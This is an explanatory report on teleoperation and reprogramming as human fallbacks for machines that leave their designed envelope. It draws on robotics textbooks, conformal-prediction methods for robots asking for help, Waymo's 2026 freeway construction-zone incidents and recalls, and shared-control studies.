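# Teleoperation and reprogramming as a human fallback for machines outside their designed envelope

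## Who does the reasoning when the machine does not

A robotic lawn mower drives across the grass, turns at the edge of the lawn and returns to its charger when the battery runs low, all without anyone steering it. It does almost no reasoning. Its manufacturer considered beforehand what lawns are like and gave it a small set of responses to suit them. Suppose the manufacturer planned for slopes of up to 20 degrees, and the mower rolls onto a 30-degree bank, where its wheels slip. None of its responses fits, so it stops, and its owner has to work out what to do. The owner could steer it off the bank from a phone, for example, or redraw the mowing area to keep it off the bank in future.

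A machine's designed envelope, or functioning envelope, is the range of tasks, environments and machine states that its designers accounted for. Makers of automated road vehicles state theirs as an operational design domain, which lists conditions such as roads, weather and speeds. When a machine is outside its envelope, a person can do the reasoning for it, an arrangement called a human fallback. The person can teleoperate the machine, which means directing it from a distance while it is still in the situation, or reprogram it, which means changing its commands, parameters, code or learned behaviour so that it acts differently afterwards. Engineers rely on human fallbacks in factories, on railways, in space and in city traffic.

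In the *Introduction* to their textbook *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) briefly make a strong claim that a machine with a good enough human fallback need not reason at all. To understand this claim, one needs to know what reasoning the machine would leave out.

### Deliberation and reaction

Deliberation is reasoning, before and during action, about which actions to take and how to perform them to reach an objective. Ghallab and colleagues tie it to prediction. The agent uses a model of its surroundings and its own abilities to simulate what different actions would do. They give the example of a bird that moves its eyes, head and body to keep a target in view. It coordinates sensing and motion precisely and purposefully, but it reacts more than it deliberates. To bend a wire into a hook to get food, or drop stones into a pitcher until the water lifts a floating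 worm within reach, the bird has to understand how one action prepares the next.

In a machine with a reactive controller, designers, learning or evolution have already selected the actions, according to the textbook chapter *Agents That Plan*. The controller is a table, a set of rules or a logic circuit that returns an action for each combination of features the sensors report. The chapter calls such controllers "compilations of the designer's knowledge". They use more memory to reduce computation. So a reactive machine can be very good at its job, and its actions can reflect a great deal of thought that someone else did earlier.

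Deliberation has several parts, and a person who takes over from a machine may have to supply any of them. The survey *Deliberation for autonomous robots* (Ingrand and Ghallab, 2017) identifies five functions: planning, acting, observing, monitoring and learning. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) adds goal reasoning, and one of its examples, a household robot, helps to tell the functions apart.

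The robot has to take a tray to the sink and some medicine to a chest. Planning means choosing and ordering actions by predicting their results. The robot cannot open the door while holding the tray, so it plans to open the door before picking up the tray. Acting means working out how to perform each step in the circumstances. To open the door, the robot identifies the type of door, grasps the knob, turns it and pulls. Observing includes finding and recognising the medicine. Monitoring compares what happened with what the plan predicted, looks for the cause of any mismatch and takes the first corrective steps. If the gripper is empty after the robot has supposedly picked up the medicine, the robot repeats the step. Goal reasoning checks whether the errand is still feasible and still serves the longer mission. Learning improves the robot's performance through its own experience, a tutor or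 outside data.

Planning gets most of the attention in research, but it can be the easy part. *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) describes a car terminal in the port of Bremen with more than 120,000 storage places. The top-level plan never changes, so a person could write it once: unload the car, unpack it, store it, wait for an order, treat it, and deliver it. Carrying it out is harder because cars arrive damaged, storage areas become unavailable, and procedures differ between brands and between retailers.

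The mower on the bank has almost none of these functions, so its owner performs them. The owner looks at the bank, works out that the wheels are slipping and finds a way down. The owner may also decide that the bank does not need mowing, which is goal reasoning.

### Autonomy and diversity

According to Ghallab and colleagues, a machine needs to deliberate for itself when it is autonomous and can perform diverse tasks in diverse environments. By autonomy, they mean that the machine performs its functions without a person directly operating it. A machine that lacks either autonomy or diversity can usually manage without deliberating, though the reasons differ in each case.

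When a machine has no autonomy, its operator already does the reasoning. A surgical robot, for example, extends what the surgeon can sense and do, but the surgeon still interprets the situation and makes the decisions, perhaps with help from planning software.

When a machine has autonomy but no diversity to handle, its designers do the reasoning in advance. Factory robots that paint, weld and assemble, vending machines, and driverless trains all run by themselves with little deliberation, because engineers have shaped both the system and its surroundings so that only the variations they allowed for can occur. Nau (2025), in lecture slides for *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, gives the example of warehouse robots from Kiva Systems, now part of Amazon Robotics. The robot follows bar-code stickers placed on the floor for it, slides under a portable shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to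 a worker. The worker then picks out the items, which is the part of the job where the objects vary.

Vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are also on the list, but unlike the warehouse robot, they work in places their makers don't control. A factory can enforce its robots' envelope by keeping everything else out. The maker of a mower can only assume that most gardens fall inside the envelope, and some, such as those with a steep bank, will not.

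According to the paper, a machine whose job calls for both autonomy and diversity is expected to need some deliberation. Examples include robots that help in the home, robots that search for survivors or explore, satellites that run themselves, and "even driverless cars". Driverless trains fall outside this group. The paper does not give the robotaxi as an example of a machine that can leave the reasoning to people, so applying its argument to robotaxis stretches it beyond its intended cases.

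### The claim and its premises

Ghallab and colleagues made a simpler version of the claim in their 2014 paper. They wrote that vacuum cleaners, mowers and similar devices "do not strictly need deliberation" because automation engineers had wisely engineered the problems out of the environment. That claim does not cover what happens when a problem returns, but in the 2016 chapter a person handles it.

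In the later version, Ghallab and colleagues conclude that a system generally does not need to deliberate if its designer can account for all the environments and tasks it will face within some envelope, and a person can take charge of deliberating outside that envelope, by teleoperation or reprogramming. In that case, a library of reactive behaviours will cover the envelope efficiently. Any state outside the envelope puts the system into a failure mode, in which a person takes deliberate action.

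Leaving deliberation out of a machine is attractive to designers because deliberation needs predictive models, which are hard to build in detail and take a lot of computation to search. But Ingrand and Ghallab count lower deployment cost among the purposes of deliberation, presumably because a robot that can deliberate needs less engineering for each new site. Leaving it out is therefore worthwhile where the sites and tasks are few or similar.

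As originally stated, the argument has two conditions. Much of it depends on the condition about the person, though this is left unstated. The breakdown below is this report's reconstruction.

1. The envelope is known: the designers can say what belongs to it, and the machine's built-in behaviours cope with everything that does.
2. The machine detects that it is leaving the envelope or has left it.
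3. It can stay safe without help until a person acts.
4. A person is reachable and free to deal with it.
5. That person sees enough of the situation and decides rightly.
6. The machine can carry out the decision.

Conclusion: designers can leave deliberation out of the machine.

The premise about the envelope requires the mower's designers to know only that their machine copes with slopes of up to 20 degrees and that they can promise nothing beyond that. They need not have foreseen a 30-degree bank. The person is there to handle whatever they did not foresee, which gives the argument most of its appeal. A person may find a response on the spot to a problem nobody thought of, whereas a stock of prepared responses will not contain one.

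The paper's phrase "failure mode" covers both detecting a problem and waiting safely. Both are easy for a mower, since a tilt sensor can detect the slope and a stationary mower on grass does little harm. A safe holding state is a condition that a machine can reach and maintain without help while someone decides what to do, and not every machine can reach one so easily.

Ghallab and colleagues themselves raise the last two premises in the 2024 book, as the challenges of teleoperation. The remote operator needs enough sensory feedback to understand the state of the environment and the task, and the system has to turn the operator's commands reliably into motion. In surgery, that means filtering the surgeon's hand movements into a precise and safe path for the scalpel, and adjusting that path as the organ moves.

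On any one occasion, the fallback works only if every premise from detection onwards holds. As an invented example, if each of the five premises holds 95 times in 100, independently of the others, all five hold about 77 times in 100. Independence is a generous assumption, because heavy rain may both take a machine out of its envelope and blur the operator's camera view. How much a failed premise matters depends on how often the machine needs help and how serious a failure is, so 77 per cent is acceptable for a mower that gets stuck twice a summer.

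### What the later book changes

The opening chapter of the 2024 book omits the passage but keeps the idea of engineering the environment to reduce diversity, which Ghallab and colleagues now recommend for domains where costs or risks are high or where actions are irreversible. In arguing for machines that learn, they also write that programming "can hardly cover all the situations the actor may face". This is consistent with the 2016 claim, which required coverage only inside an envelope, but it suggests that the envelope will be narrow for many machines.

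The claim itself appears much later, in different words, in a chapter on robot motion. There, "cognitive autonomy" means a robot's ability to understand what it senses and to decide on that basis how best to pursue its task. A robot with a single task or a single type of environment needs little of it. A robot that faces diverse tasks or environments needs either to be autonomous or to have "a human in the loop to drive the robot".

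In 2016 the person stepped in when an otherwise autonomous machine met something unforeseen, but in the restatement the person is an alternative to autonomy for the whole of a varied job, such as surgery or planetary exploration. The restatement no longer mentions reprogramming.

The paper also gives the example of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which operators at first controlled at the level of their motors. With communication delays of up to 40 minutes, this limited remote operation to a few metres a day. Their successors, Curiosity and Perseverance, handle more of their own motion, but people still direct the exploration. The paper concludes that cognitive autonomy becomes critical when diversity makes it impossible to engineer everything in advance and teleoperation is too expensive or not feasible, as with a fleet of coordinated drones.

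The later book still allows for deliberation to happen outside the machine. It no longer says outright that the machine does not need to deliberate if the two conditions hold. Instead, it considers cost, delay and feasibility, which are directly relevant to whether a person is available and how long the machine has to wait.

### A matter of degree

Both books treat the question as a matter of degree. Ghallab and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the need for deliberation generally rises with the need for autonomy and diversity, which leaves room for exceptions. They saw the same pattern in nature. Sponges and worms have adapted to stable niches apparently without much deliberation, while species that faced rapid change and varied living conditions had to develop more of it.

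A person can therefore take over some of the functions and leave the rest to the machine. Ghallab and colleagues describe task-level teleoperation, in which the operator orders a task, such as sewing a line of sutures or closing an underwater valve, and the robot translates the order into precise movements under the operator's supervision. The operator plans and chooses the goals, while the robot still does much of the acting.

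Even a machine that supposedly does no deliberation must detect that it needs help before it can call for it, and monitoring is one of the functions of deliberation. The 2024 book counts even hardware monitoring as deliberation, despite the objection that it is too low-level, because an actor's reasoning relies on knowing the current status of its own platform. A tilt switch can hardly be said to reason. But a machine that has to recognise many different ways of being outside its designed envelope needs some expectation of how things should be going and a way to compare that expectation with events, which is monitoring in the full sense. It therefore seems best to read "no deliberation" as "very little, and mostly of the kind that ends in a request for help".

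The border between reacting and deliberating can also move. The 2016 chapter points out that learning can compile complex deliberation into low-level commands, so that a machine does by reflex what it once had to work out. The 2024 book discusses end-to-end learning, in which training produces a complete reactive function from situations to actions. It says such functions can be effective and efficient but are usually black boxes, "difficult to explain, verify or validate". This matters for fallbacks because training may give a machine many more reactions than anyone could write by hand, but its designers may know much less precisely where those reactions stop working.

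### During the event or between attempts

The 2016 claim mentions teleoperation and reprogramming in one breath, as if either would do. They put the person in rather different positions.

An operator who steers the mower off the bank sees the result of each movement and can correct the next one. Ghallab and colleagues describe acting in general this way, as a closed loop with feedback from observed effects. The operator must be available when the mower gets stuck, and the connection must last until the job is done. Steering the mower remotely doesn't change the machine, so if it climbs the bank again next week, it will get stuck again and someone will have to steer it off.

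Someone who reprograms the mower works between one attempt and the next. There may be time to study what happened, ask a colleague or try the change in simulation. But the mower will be alone when the change takes effect, so the programmer has to predict how it will behave, and a wrong prediction shows up only on the next attempt. This is closer to what the paper calls planning, which looks ahead without feedback. The programmer repeats the designer's original work with one more case to learn from.

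The great advantage of reprogramming over remote steering is that its effect lasts. Better traction control might let the mower climb the bank, which would widen its envelope. Redrawing the boundary would keep the mower off the bank without making it more capable, so the grass there would stay long. Either change would mean fewer calls to the owner.

The six premises apply to both methods, but each method depends on some more than others. Teleoperation depends especially on a person being free when the machine needs help. Reprogramming can be slower, provided the machine can wait safely or somebody can fetch it. It depends more than teleoperation on the person deciding correctly, because the decision has to hold in situations the person will not be watching, and perhaps for every other machine that receives the same update.

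Long signal delays blur the distinction between teleoperation and reprogramming. The paper classes the early Mars rovers as teleoperated, and by the usual meaning of the word they were. But a controller who may wait 40 minutes to learn how a movement went cannot correct it halfway. The controller has to commit to a stretch of driving before seeing how it begins, and until the signal returns, this is much more like writing a program than steering.

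## The designed envelope and how a machine can tell it has left it

People use the word "envelope" for the conditions that designers state, the conditions a machine can handle and the conditions its software registers, and all three can differ. The mower's manual gives its slope limit as 20 degrees. On short, dry grass the mower might manage 24 degrees, and on wet leaves its wheels might slip at 15. If its tilt sensor works loose, its software may register level ground on any slope.

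A machine's designed envelope is the set of situations for which its designers gave it a response they expected to work. One such situation might be mowing a 15-degree slope in the rain with worn tyres. The designers may have been wrong, so a machine can fail inside its envelope. It can also, with luck, cope with a situation they didn't account for.

For road vehicles, the stated conditions are called the operational design domain. SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines this as the operating conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to work. These can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and features that the road or traffic must have or lack. California's legal definition is similar.

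One real example is the *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) from Waymo, a robotaxi company. It covers every type of road accessible for ride-hailing, including freeways, at all speed limits and all hours. It covers all rain and fog but excludes driverless operation in widespread snow or ice. It doesn't mention construction zones, although Waymo reserves the right to restrict its cars "around certain road features". A freeway with one lane closed for repairs is therefore inside the stated domain. A statement of this kind can't establish whether the cars can handle such a freeway or whether their software will detect the closure.

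### Four possible cases

A machine requests help based on what its software registers, which may not match its real situation. In the table below, "inside" and "outside" are relative to the conditions the machine can actually handle, because those determine whether it needs a person.

| | Software registers no difficulty | Software registers a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is inside | Normal operation: nobody needs to act | Needless request: the machine waits, and a person spends time on something it could have handled |
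| Machine is outside | Undetected exit: the machine carries on, and no request goes out | Detected exit: the machine asks for help, and the fallback starts |

A machine must detect that it has left its designed envelope to request human help when it needs it. If it doesn't, even a skilled operator can't help unless someone else raises the alarm, such as a passenger, a police officer or an employee watching the fleet.

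Designers could reduce undetected exits by making the machine request help at the slightest sign that it has left its envelope, but needless requests would quickly take up operators' time. Suppose a car is outside its envelope for one minute of driving in 10,000, and its detector flags every such minute but also 1 per cent of ordinary minutes. The car will then make about 100 needless requests for each genuine one.

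Cautious requests for help can cause delays when many machines send them at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. At about 5 pm, these requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed down. Some cars sat at junctions, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

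Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This doesn't show that the requests for help were unnecessary, and dark traffic lights may not have caused all the stops. Waymo says it would take an expert review of each stop to be certain whether the help was necessary. But the company has since set up a way to mark areas without power, which reduces requests by giving the cars more context. This suggests that the cars could have handled many of the junctions with better information.

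A machine may also detect a difficulty but respond to it wrongly. Waymo cars on faster roads might detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### Ways of detecting an exit

The simplest method is to check a sensor reading against a rule. A designer chooses a quantity, such as tilt, sets a limit and specifies what happens when a reading crosses it. If the mower's sensor can be wrong by two degrees, the alarm should sound at 18 degrees rather than 20. The designer can also fit two sensors and make the mower stop if they disagree, which would catch the loose one. Such checks are easy to understand and test, but they cover only quantities that someone thought of and a sensor can measure. No sensor measures whether a lane is closed, so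 software has to infer it from cones, signs and parked trucks, and can get it wrong.

Another method compares what the machine predicted with what happened. Suppose the mower's wheels have turned far enough to carry it one metre, but its position sensor shows it has moved only 20 centimetres. The 80-centimetre gap means the wheels are slipping. A single gap may be a measurement error, so designers often add up the gaps over time and trigger the alarm when the total passes a limit.

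With this method, nobody has to foresee the cause. Wet leaves, ice and a dog holding on to the mower would all produce a gap between what the machine predicted and what happened. But the method can detect a problem only after it has an effect that the machine predicted wrongly, which may be too late. A car in an empty closed lane steers and accelerates as its software predicts, so the method would not detect the problem until the car reached the workers.

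A machine can also measure how unfamiliar its input is. During development, engineers convert each training image into a list of numbers that summarises its content. The software later converts each new image in the same way and measures its distance from the training images. It raises an alarm if that distance is greater than, say, 99 per cent of the distances found among familiar images. Alternatively, engineers can train several networks on the same task and treat differences between their outputs as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

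These measures can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to the kind of images they had trained on. Unfamiliarity is also not the same as danger. A car painted with zebra stripes is unusual but harmless to follow. Traffic cones and freeway lanes are both familiar, but the danger depends on how someone has arranged the cones.

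### Conformal requests for help

All these methods need a threshold, and engineers often set it by judgement. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) set it with a statistical technique called conformal prediction, so that the robot's error rate had a known limit. The language models used in the paper are now old, but the technique works with any model that can score each possible action.

In one example, a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. A language model writes a short list of possible actions, including "none of these", and gives each a probability. These probabilities can be badly overconfident, so the robot can't rely on them until it has measured how they relate to the model's accuracy.

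To do this, the researchers collect a calibration set of situations in which they know the correct action. They score each situation as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct action, so a high score means the model had little confidence in that action. They then choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the N scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − q. It performs the action if only one remains and asks a person to choose if several do.

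In an invented example with 99 calibration situations and an acceptable error rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, an action survives when its probability is at least 0.2. With the plastic bowl at 0.55 and the metal bowl at 0.35, both survive and the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the probabilities might be 0.93 and 0.04, and the robot would go ahead.

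The method guarantees that the correct action will be among the survivors at least 90 per cent of the time, provided the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct action survives. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on the lowest probability that the correct action received at any step, so that the guarantee covered the whole task.

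Lowering the permitted error rate, ε, makes the robot ask for help more often. It raises q, which lets less probable actions remain as options, so the robot more often has several to choose from. Designers can therefore deliberately trade undetected errors against requests for help, which is an advance on setting a threshold by intuition.

But the guarantee is an average over situations. Suppose 2 household requests in 100 fall outside what the robot can handle. The robot could be confidently wrong about both, and so fail to detect that it had left its envelope, yet still meet its 90 per cent target if it got no more than 8 of the other 98 wrong.

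A more basic problem is that conformal prediction assumes new situations resemble the calibration set. This assumption is weakest outside the envelope, where the fallback matters most, because a situation that nobody accounted for is unlikely to be in the set. Designers could add 30-degree banks to the mower's calibration set, but the set would still lack other situations they hadn't accounted for. Conformal prediction works well for detecting when a familiar kind of situation is ambiguous, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will detect an unfamiliar kind.

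*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao et al., 2025) relaxes the assumption by letting the threshold change while the robot works, because the person teaching it may change their behaviour. In methods of this type with a 10 per cent target, each miss makes the robot more cautious by nine small steps and each success makes it less cautious by one. These steps balance when the robot misses one time in ten, so the long-run error rate stays near the target even if conditions change. However, the robot adapts by making mistakes, and someone has to tell it about them. That may be tolerable for a robot arm sorting cups, but each mistake on a freeway could put a car among road workers.

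Other researchers have extended conformal thresholds to robots that produce movements directly instead of choosing from a list of actions. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) builds a detector from successful runs alone, with a threshold that varies over the course of the task. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) trains a detector on the internal signals of robot control models and tests it on tasks that were missing from its training. That test is harder and more relevant, but a new task for the same robot is still a milder surprise than what happens on a public road.

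### Waymo on the freeways in 2026

Waymo's difficulty with construction zones began before 2026. In May 2024, NHTSA listed driving into construction zones among the incidents it raised with the company. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases the following spring in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

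Elliot Slade, a passenger, described a ride of this kind to the New York Times, in an article The Star reprinted as *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*. He and his fiancée were returning to San Francisco in May when their car swerved through the cones and accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane. It wove past a truck and workers while highway patrol officers sounded their sirens and shouted at it to stop. Slade said he pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway on its own.

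The June software update made cars better at detecting construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but its cars started entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, presumably including the three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes closed with cones.

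The other incident that drew attention took place on Interstate 280 on 6 November. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, using their cars to hold traffic back while someone cleared debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a passenger's video in which a Waymo car came up to the stopped traffic, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers moved their cars to close the gap, and the Waymo eventually returned to its lane. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

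California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, for both testing and passenger service, effective 11 November. The order became public on 17 November. In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a DMV spokesman blames "recurring incursions" into zones where workers and equipment were present and calls the operations an imminent hazard to public safety. He also told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents of 18 May. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problems.

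Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists the markets as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One, over closed freeway lanes, still had no final remedy at the end of November, and Waymo removed the cars' ability to use freeways in the meantime. The other concerned people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces this second recall to a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update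 for it on 6 November. A human driver would assume that an officer behind a passing truck is still there, but a machine may need its designers to build that assumption in.

### Whether the cars asked for help

NHTSA's report on the spring entries doesn't state whether any of the 13 cars requested remote assistance. The DMV's public statements about its order and the accounts of the November recall in Rivers, Wilkins and Claims Journal don't mention requests either. So the published evidence doesn't establish whether these exits went undetected or whether some cars requested help and got no useful answer in time.

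The report on the spring entries gives two possible causes, which the table would treat differently. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, in which case the zone would not have triggered a request for help. Or the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, in which case a car may have detected the cones and driven between them anyway, much as cars detected floodwater and kept going.

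Most of the cars probably didn't request advice before they entered the zones. The report describes them as driving at speed there, whereas a car with a pending request about a dark traffic light waits for the answer. But freeway requests may work differently, since stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. The car at the traffic break hesitated, perhaps because it was waiting for advice or perhaps only because its software was choosing between two paths.

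Waymo's remedy in June included changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car enters a freeway construction zone. Remote staff had evidently been able to do less than Waymo wanted. The remedy still doesn't show how they would learn that a car needed them. Slade, who called for support, was a passenger who could see the problem, so the call isn't evidence that the car had detected anything.

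Regulators can find out which premise of the fallback argument failed in the freeway entries by asking for the details NHTSA requested from a company in a separate investigation. For each incident, NHTSA asked when the system requested remote assistance, where the assistance came from and how long the delay was.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicles, thinks the general problem is that the cars often don't detect that they are in trouble and so don't request help, as he told the New York Times in the article that The Star reprinted. Waymo's spokeswoman replied that the rate of unusual incidents was falling as the company expanded. Both could be right, since the rate could fall even if the cars fail to detect most of the remaining incidents.

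### Listing an envelope in advance

The argument for leaving deliberation out of a machine depends on designers being able to specify its envelope. They can most plausibly do this for trains and warehouse robots. An automated metro train runs on a fenced track, and the signalling system allows it to enter each stretch only after equipment has confirmed that conditions are right. Without that permission the train stops, so its designers don't need to list everything that might block the line. A warehouse robot similarly follows floor markers and can stop if it fails to find the next one.

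A car on an open road gets no such confirmation. It would hardly move if it waited for proof that each lane was open, so it has to assume a lane is open unless it detects evidence of a closure. If it misses a cone or sign, it can leave its envelope without detecting that it has, whereas a missed signal on the metro causes a needless stop.

Designers can foresee construction zones, as Waymo and NHTSA both did, but it is hard to write a test for them that a machine can apply to every arrangement of cones, signs, trucks and workers. The mower's designers could express their limit as a single number. "No construction zones" is just as easy to write down, but to check it, a machine needs much of the understanding that the designers hoped to leave to a person.

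Police officers make the problem harder by making up instructions on the spot, which a list of rules prepared in advance won't contain. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by a traffic break after moving to California. When he saw an officer swerving across the road with lights on, common sense told him to slow down. Hogan argues that driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following, and that people create temporary order with nods and waves when the usual rules break down.

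The industry calls such situations "edge cases", which suggests they are too rare to list. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objects in the same article that some are edge cases only for autonomous vehicles, since crowds at a marathon or a festival are part of a normal weekend in a big city. If he is right, a poor list may reflect too little attention to ordinary city life as well as the limits of foresight.

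Waymo doesn't rely on a complete list. Franklin Trujillo, who leads its expansion into new cities, says the goal is for the cars to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before". The company gives about 500,000 paid rides a week and reports 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and it says the freeway entries caused no collisions or injuries. This is good evidence that the cars can handle most of what they meet on the road, but weaker evidence about the safety of road workers, who face a rare but severe risk when a car enters their lane at speed. It also doesn't show that the cars request help when they need it.

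Some boundaries can be sent to a car, so it doesn't have to detect them. Sierra Daily News reports that under California's new rules, local emergency officials can send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, which cars must then leave or avoid. Similarly, Waymo's June remedy included better identification of planned construction zones, which would have been relevant to the six Phoenix cars. Neither measure would have helped much at the traffic break, which officers set up without contacting the company.

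Waymo's interim response in November was to shrink the envelope by excluding freeways. A car can check this rule against a map before it sets off, which is almost as simple as reading a tilt sensor. But the rule also prevents freeway trips on which all the lanes would have been open.

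## Teleoperation, from remote control to remote advice

Once a machine has requested help, the operator may steer it (remote control), correct its steering (shared control), give it a task (supervisory control) or just answer a question (remote assistance). The person takes over less of the reasoning with each step down this list. All four are teleoperation in the broad sense, but vehicle companies often use the word only for remote control, which is why some of them deny teleoperating their cars.

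Suppose a small delivery vehicle with nobody on board finds a fallen branch across its lane, and the only way around it crosses a solid line into the oncoming lane. The vehicle's software can detect the branch and could plot a path past it, but its designers have not allowed it to cross solid lines, so it stops and requests help. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an animal blocks the road and the vehicle may need a person's help to comply with traffic law.

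### Remote control

In remote control, the operator commands the machine's motion directly. For road vehicles the usual term is remote driving. The operator of the delivery vehicle watches the camera images, looks for oncoming traffic, and steers across the line and back. The vehicle may keep a few automatic responses, such as emergency braking. Even a manually controlled drone may stabilise its own flight, as Murphy (2019) notes in *Telesystems*, a set of slides for her robotics textbook.

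Remote control fits the claim by Ghallab and colleagues best, because the machine needs no plan or understanding of solid lines. But the operator has to do everything through a video link. Tener and Lanir point out that a remote driver can't feel the vehicle accelerate, sense the slope of the road or hear the vehicle's surroundings, and that signal delays make this worse.

The handover is also difficult, because an operator who takes over the delivery vehicle hasn't seen the street it has just driven down. Murphy advises engineers always to include a way to teleoperate a robot so that they can debug and recover it, but warns them not to count on teleoperation as "Plan B" unless they have designed a smooth transfer of control.

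### Shared control

In shared control, the operator and the machine both issue commands at the same time, and software combines them. The simplest method is a weighted average:

u = a·u_person + (1 − a)·u_machine

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, such as a steering angle, and a is a number between 0 and 1. When a is 1, the operator has full remote control, and when a is 0, the machine drives itself. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, reviewed 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and counted 32 that blended inputs, making blending the most common approach after optimisation methods.

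The operator's weight, *a*, determines whose judgement prevails when the operator and the machine disagree. If the designers fix it at 0.3, the operator can never fully overrule the machine. If they set it to 1 whenever the operator touches the controls, the machine can't correct the operator's mistakes.

An intermediate value of *a* can be worse than either extreme. Suppose the delivery vehicle's operator turns the wheels 20 degrees to the left to pass the branch, while the software keeps them straight and plans to stop. With *a* at 0.5, the wheels turn 10 degrees and the vehicle may drive into the end of the branch, although either going round it or stopping would have been safe. Averaging suits cases where the operator and the software choose the same action and differ only in the details.

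Designers can avoid this problem by letting a change from moment to moment. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three rules for doing so on a robot arm. The arm had a pretrained model that turned camera images and a written instruction into movements. Under the takeover rule, a was 1 whenever the person moved the controls and 0 otherwise. Under the equal rule, it was 0.5 whenever the person moved them. The third rule compared the directions of the two commands. It set a near 0 when they matched, at 0.5 when they were at right angles and near 1 when they were opposed, so the person gained control by disagreeing. (Zhou and colleagues attach the weight to the machine, so their own numbers run the other way.)

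Thirteen people used the physical arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam.

| Method | Success with the physical arm | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Remote control alone | 34.5% | 44.0% |
| Takeover rule | 77.4% | 65.5% |
| Equal rule | 64.3% | 44.0% |
| Agreement rule | 67.2% | 75.0% |

With the physical arm, every combination did much better than the person or the robot alone, and people had to intervene less than half the time. The equal rule gave no advantage in simulation. Zhou and colleagues think this was because one task had the same problem as the branch, requiring people to push steadily against the robot's own movement.

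The takeover rule did best on the physical arm, but 13 people are too few to rank the three rules with confidence. Under that rule, the person and the robot take turns instead of having their commands averaged, which engineers call traded control. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) also reports similar outcomes for sharing and switching when people steered a telepresence robot, although the researchers had expected sharing to reduce the workload.

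The agreement rule assumes that when the person and the machine disagree, the person is right. That makes sense for an arm that fails 11 out of 12 attempts on its own, but it would be harder to defend for a car that usually drives better than a tired operator looking at a screen.

### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, the person sets a goal and the machine works out the movements. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed the idea in 1967. Hagenow and colleagues say it was meant for settings where direct control wasn't feasible, such as those with long signal delays. The term later came to cover many kinds of teleoperation, but the original meaning is more useful here.

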